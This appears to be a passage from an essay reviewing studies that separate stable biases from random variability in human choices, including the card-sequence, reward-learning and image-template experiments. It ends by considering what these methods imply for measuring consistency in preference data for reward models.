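Behavior can look noisy without being random. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) propose in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that suboptimal inference, a faulty way of combining evidence, is a major source of variability alongside noise in the brain. A faulty rule produces errors that vary from trial to trial because the evidence varies.

Suppose someone sees eight cards and has to judge which of two decks the cards favor overall, but always ignores the first four. If the cards vary in strength and each is equally likely to favor either deck, this person's answer will differ from the one all eight cards support about a quarter of the time. A researcher who assumed that people use every card would have to attribute those answers to noise.

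Repeats would reveal the mistake, because the person would always give the same answer to the same eight cards. But if the previous trial determined which four cards they ignored, they would repeat only about 67% of their answers, even though a fixed rule produced all of them. Repeats can therefore show that some apparent noise is a stable response to the stimulus, but not that the rest is random.

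In the talk *What limits performance in decision making* (2015), Alexandre Pouget, a co-author of the paper, uses rodents' sense of smell as an example to argue that suboptimal inference can be mistaken for neural noise. The Drugowitsch Lab (2020) later described a study, done with Pouget's group and one other, in which variable behavior could result from suboptimal assumptions.

*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends separating the two explanations by fitting models that combine different strategies with precise or imprecise execution. Unlike repeated choices, this method can test only strategies that researchers have thought of.

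### Repeating whole sequences of evidence

In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (2016), Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues used repeated choices to divide people's errors into stable biases and random variability. Participants saw 2 to 16 cards in quick succession, each with a tilted pattern, and judged which of two or three decks the cards came from. Tilts varied widely within each deck, so people had to combine the evidence from several cards.

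People made more errors than an ideal observer, who would weigh every card correctly. The variability behind these errors grew almost in proportion to the number of cards, which suggested a problem in combining the cards, because mistakes in choosing the final response wouldn't depend on how many there were. Poor perception couldn't explain the errors either. When people judged only the last card, they could distinguish tilts about 2.4 degrees apart. That threshold would have had to be about 21 degrees for perception alone to explain their judgments of whole sequences.

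In a third experiment, Drugowitsch and colleagues repeated sequences of four, eight or 12 cards at different points in the session. None of the 18 people in the analysis reported noticing the repeats. Stable biases accounted for 33% of the departure from ideal choices with two decks and 37% with three. The rest varied between repeats.

They also showed each sequence with the cards in a different order, with the tilts mirrored around the deck's average, or with both changes. Neither change would affect an ideal observer's choices, but both made people less consistent. People gave too much weight to recent cards and to patterns that were nearly horizontal or vertical. These habits explained 72% of the stable biases with two decks and 46% with three. The stable biases they didn't explain made up about 9% of the total departure from ideal choices with two decks and about 20% with three.

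The split between bias and variability was similar in the first and second halves of the experiment, and for repeats that were close together or far apart, so slow drift is an unlikely explanation for the variability. The researchers also allowed for occasional lapses of attention and for a tendency to favor the deck that had just been correct. They conclude that imprecise computation in the brain limits the "ultimate predictability" of human choices. Repeated choices can't establish this, because these checks would not detect an influence that changes from trial to trial, such as which cards someone happens to notice. Like Wang and Wilson's 86%, the two thirds is an upper limit on true randomness.

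The stable share seems much higher here than in the slot-machine study, but the two studies divided different totals. Drugowitsch and colleagues divided all departures from ideal choices, whereas Wang and Wilson divided only what remained after fitting each person's habits. After removing the two known habits from the card data, the stable share of the remainder is about 12% with two decks and 24% with three, close to Wang and Wilson's 14%, or 27% after correction.

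#### Learning from rewards

Imprecision also accumulates when people learn from rewards. After each payoff, people update their estimate of an option's value imprecisely, and the errors affect later choices. Most choices of an option that seems worse come from this learning noise, so researchers who attribute all of them to deliberate exploration will overestimate how much people explore. Brain activity and pupil dilation partly predict the variation in learning from one trial to the next, so physiological measurements may help predict some variability that a model given only the rewards cannot.

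The amount of noise also depends on the task. In *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, participants learned more precisely but chose more variably in more volatile conditions. Noise estimates from a less volatile condition would therefore be too high for learning and too low for choice in a more volatile one.

### Judging vision models by self-agreement

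Researchers can also compare how often a model agrees with people to how often people agree with themselves. Neri asked people which of two noisy images contained a faint striped patch. In some blocks of 100 trials, the last 50 trials repeated the first 50 in a new order. He used people's self-agreement to calculate the range of agreement that the best possible model could reach with them, and checked whether each model fell within it.

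The simplest model compares each image with a template and picks the better match. Neri estimated separate templates for four kinds of visual noise. The model's agreement with people fell within the range and didn't differ significantly from the middle. Neri acknowledges that this is compatible with the best possible performance but doesn't establish it.

Further tests showed that no single template could explain people's responses to all four kinds of noise. When the noise consisted of striped patches at various angles, horizontal stripes made people less likely to choose an image. When each pixel varied separately, the template that best described people's choices had no horizontal component. Neri reproduced both results with a model that divides an image's match to the template by the combined strength of its vertical and horizontal patterns. This model's agreement with people was also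 near the middle of the range. Testing the models on several kinds of image could show which was right, which measuring their agreement with people could not do.

Agreement can also be well above chance when a model responds to none of the random details that influence people. If a person and a model each find the patch 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 62.5% of trials. Neri calculated a baseline to identify such cases. Comparisons in which one reply is plainly bad could raise a reward model's agreement with people in the same way.

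#### The texture-boundary study

*Modeling second-order boundary perception* tested models of how people judge the tilt of a boundary between two textures. Its better models came within about two percentage points of the observers' self-agreement, which is only a lower bound on the accuracy ceiling.

The study reports that these gaps are not statistically significant, but with only five observers, its test couldn't have found a significant difference at the usual 5% level, however large the gaps. A two-sided paired rank test on five people can't give a p-value below 0.0625, and several of the reported values are 0.063.

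The researchers also tested a version of the model that picks each answer at random according to its predicted probabilities. It came closer to the observers' overall accuracy than the version that always gives the likelier answer, which was too accurate by about six to eight percentage points. But the random version agreed with the observers' individual answers 7.5 to 8.8 points less often than the observers agreed with themselves, depending on how the researchers fitted it.

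A model with exactly the right probabilities would have no such gap. If the model is calibrated, the gap is twice its systematic squared error, for the same reason as in the earlier check on excess agreement. On that assumption, the gaps imply that its probabilities were typically off by roughly 20 percentage points. This suggests that the model missed substantial structure, even though its deterministic version seemed almost complete.

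The fitted noise levels reflected real differences between observers. Those whose data gave larger model weights (equivalent to a higher β) also agreed with themselves more often, with correlations of about 0.95 across the five observers. A noise parameter can therefore rank people correctly by consistency even when it includes some structure that the model missed.

In another experiment, three observers judged boundaries that were all equally faint. The study estimated the trial-by-trial correlation between the model's leaning towards one answer and each observer's, which averaged about 0.25. A perfect model's correlation would be the square root of the repeatable share of the observer's variability. That maximum would be 0.25 if the share were 6% and 0.71 if it were 50%. The paper reports no repeats for this experiment, so the correlation doesn't show how much the model missed.

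### From the laboratory to preference judgments

None of these experiments shows a model at its ceiling. The slot-machine and card studies found stable responses that their starting models lacked. In the boundary study, the random version fell short, which suggests that the model there lacked some too. The permitted range for Neri's models was too wide to tell whether they were nearly perfect, clearly incomplete or somewhere in between.

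Developers of reward models can use the same methods, but they shouldn't reuse the percentages, because the repeatable share depends on what the model already includes, how difficult the choices are and which influences the researcher holds fixed.

Laboratory tasks also make repeats easier to collect. People can judge hundreds of noisy images or slot-machine games in an hour, and they are unlikely to recognise one when it is repeated. In a preference study, two replies to a personal question take longer to read and are easier to remember. Wang and Wilson's 65 participants gave about 4,200 repeated pairs, and the interval for the repeatable share was still 5% to 29%. A preference study with a few hundred pairs would usually give a less precise estimate.

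The laboratory tasks also had correct answers or payoffs, and participants received feedback on their choices. Someone comparing two AI replies may have no external standard to learn from. Keswani and colleagues' study of kidney allocation is closer to comparing replies in this respect, but its fictional patients had only eight features, and AI replies can differ in many more ways.

The altered repeats in the card experiment could be particularly useful for reward models. To test the assumption that headings don't affect people's choices, developers could show some comparisons twice in the same form and others once with headings and once without, with the same delay and a random order of replies. If people agree with themselves less often when the headings change, then headings affect their choices, even if some people like them and others dislike them. Like tests for drift, this one needs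 many pairs to detect small effects. It would also miss a preference for headings that affects both replies equally, so developers should remove the headings from only one reply in each altered comparison.
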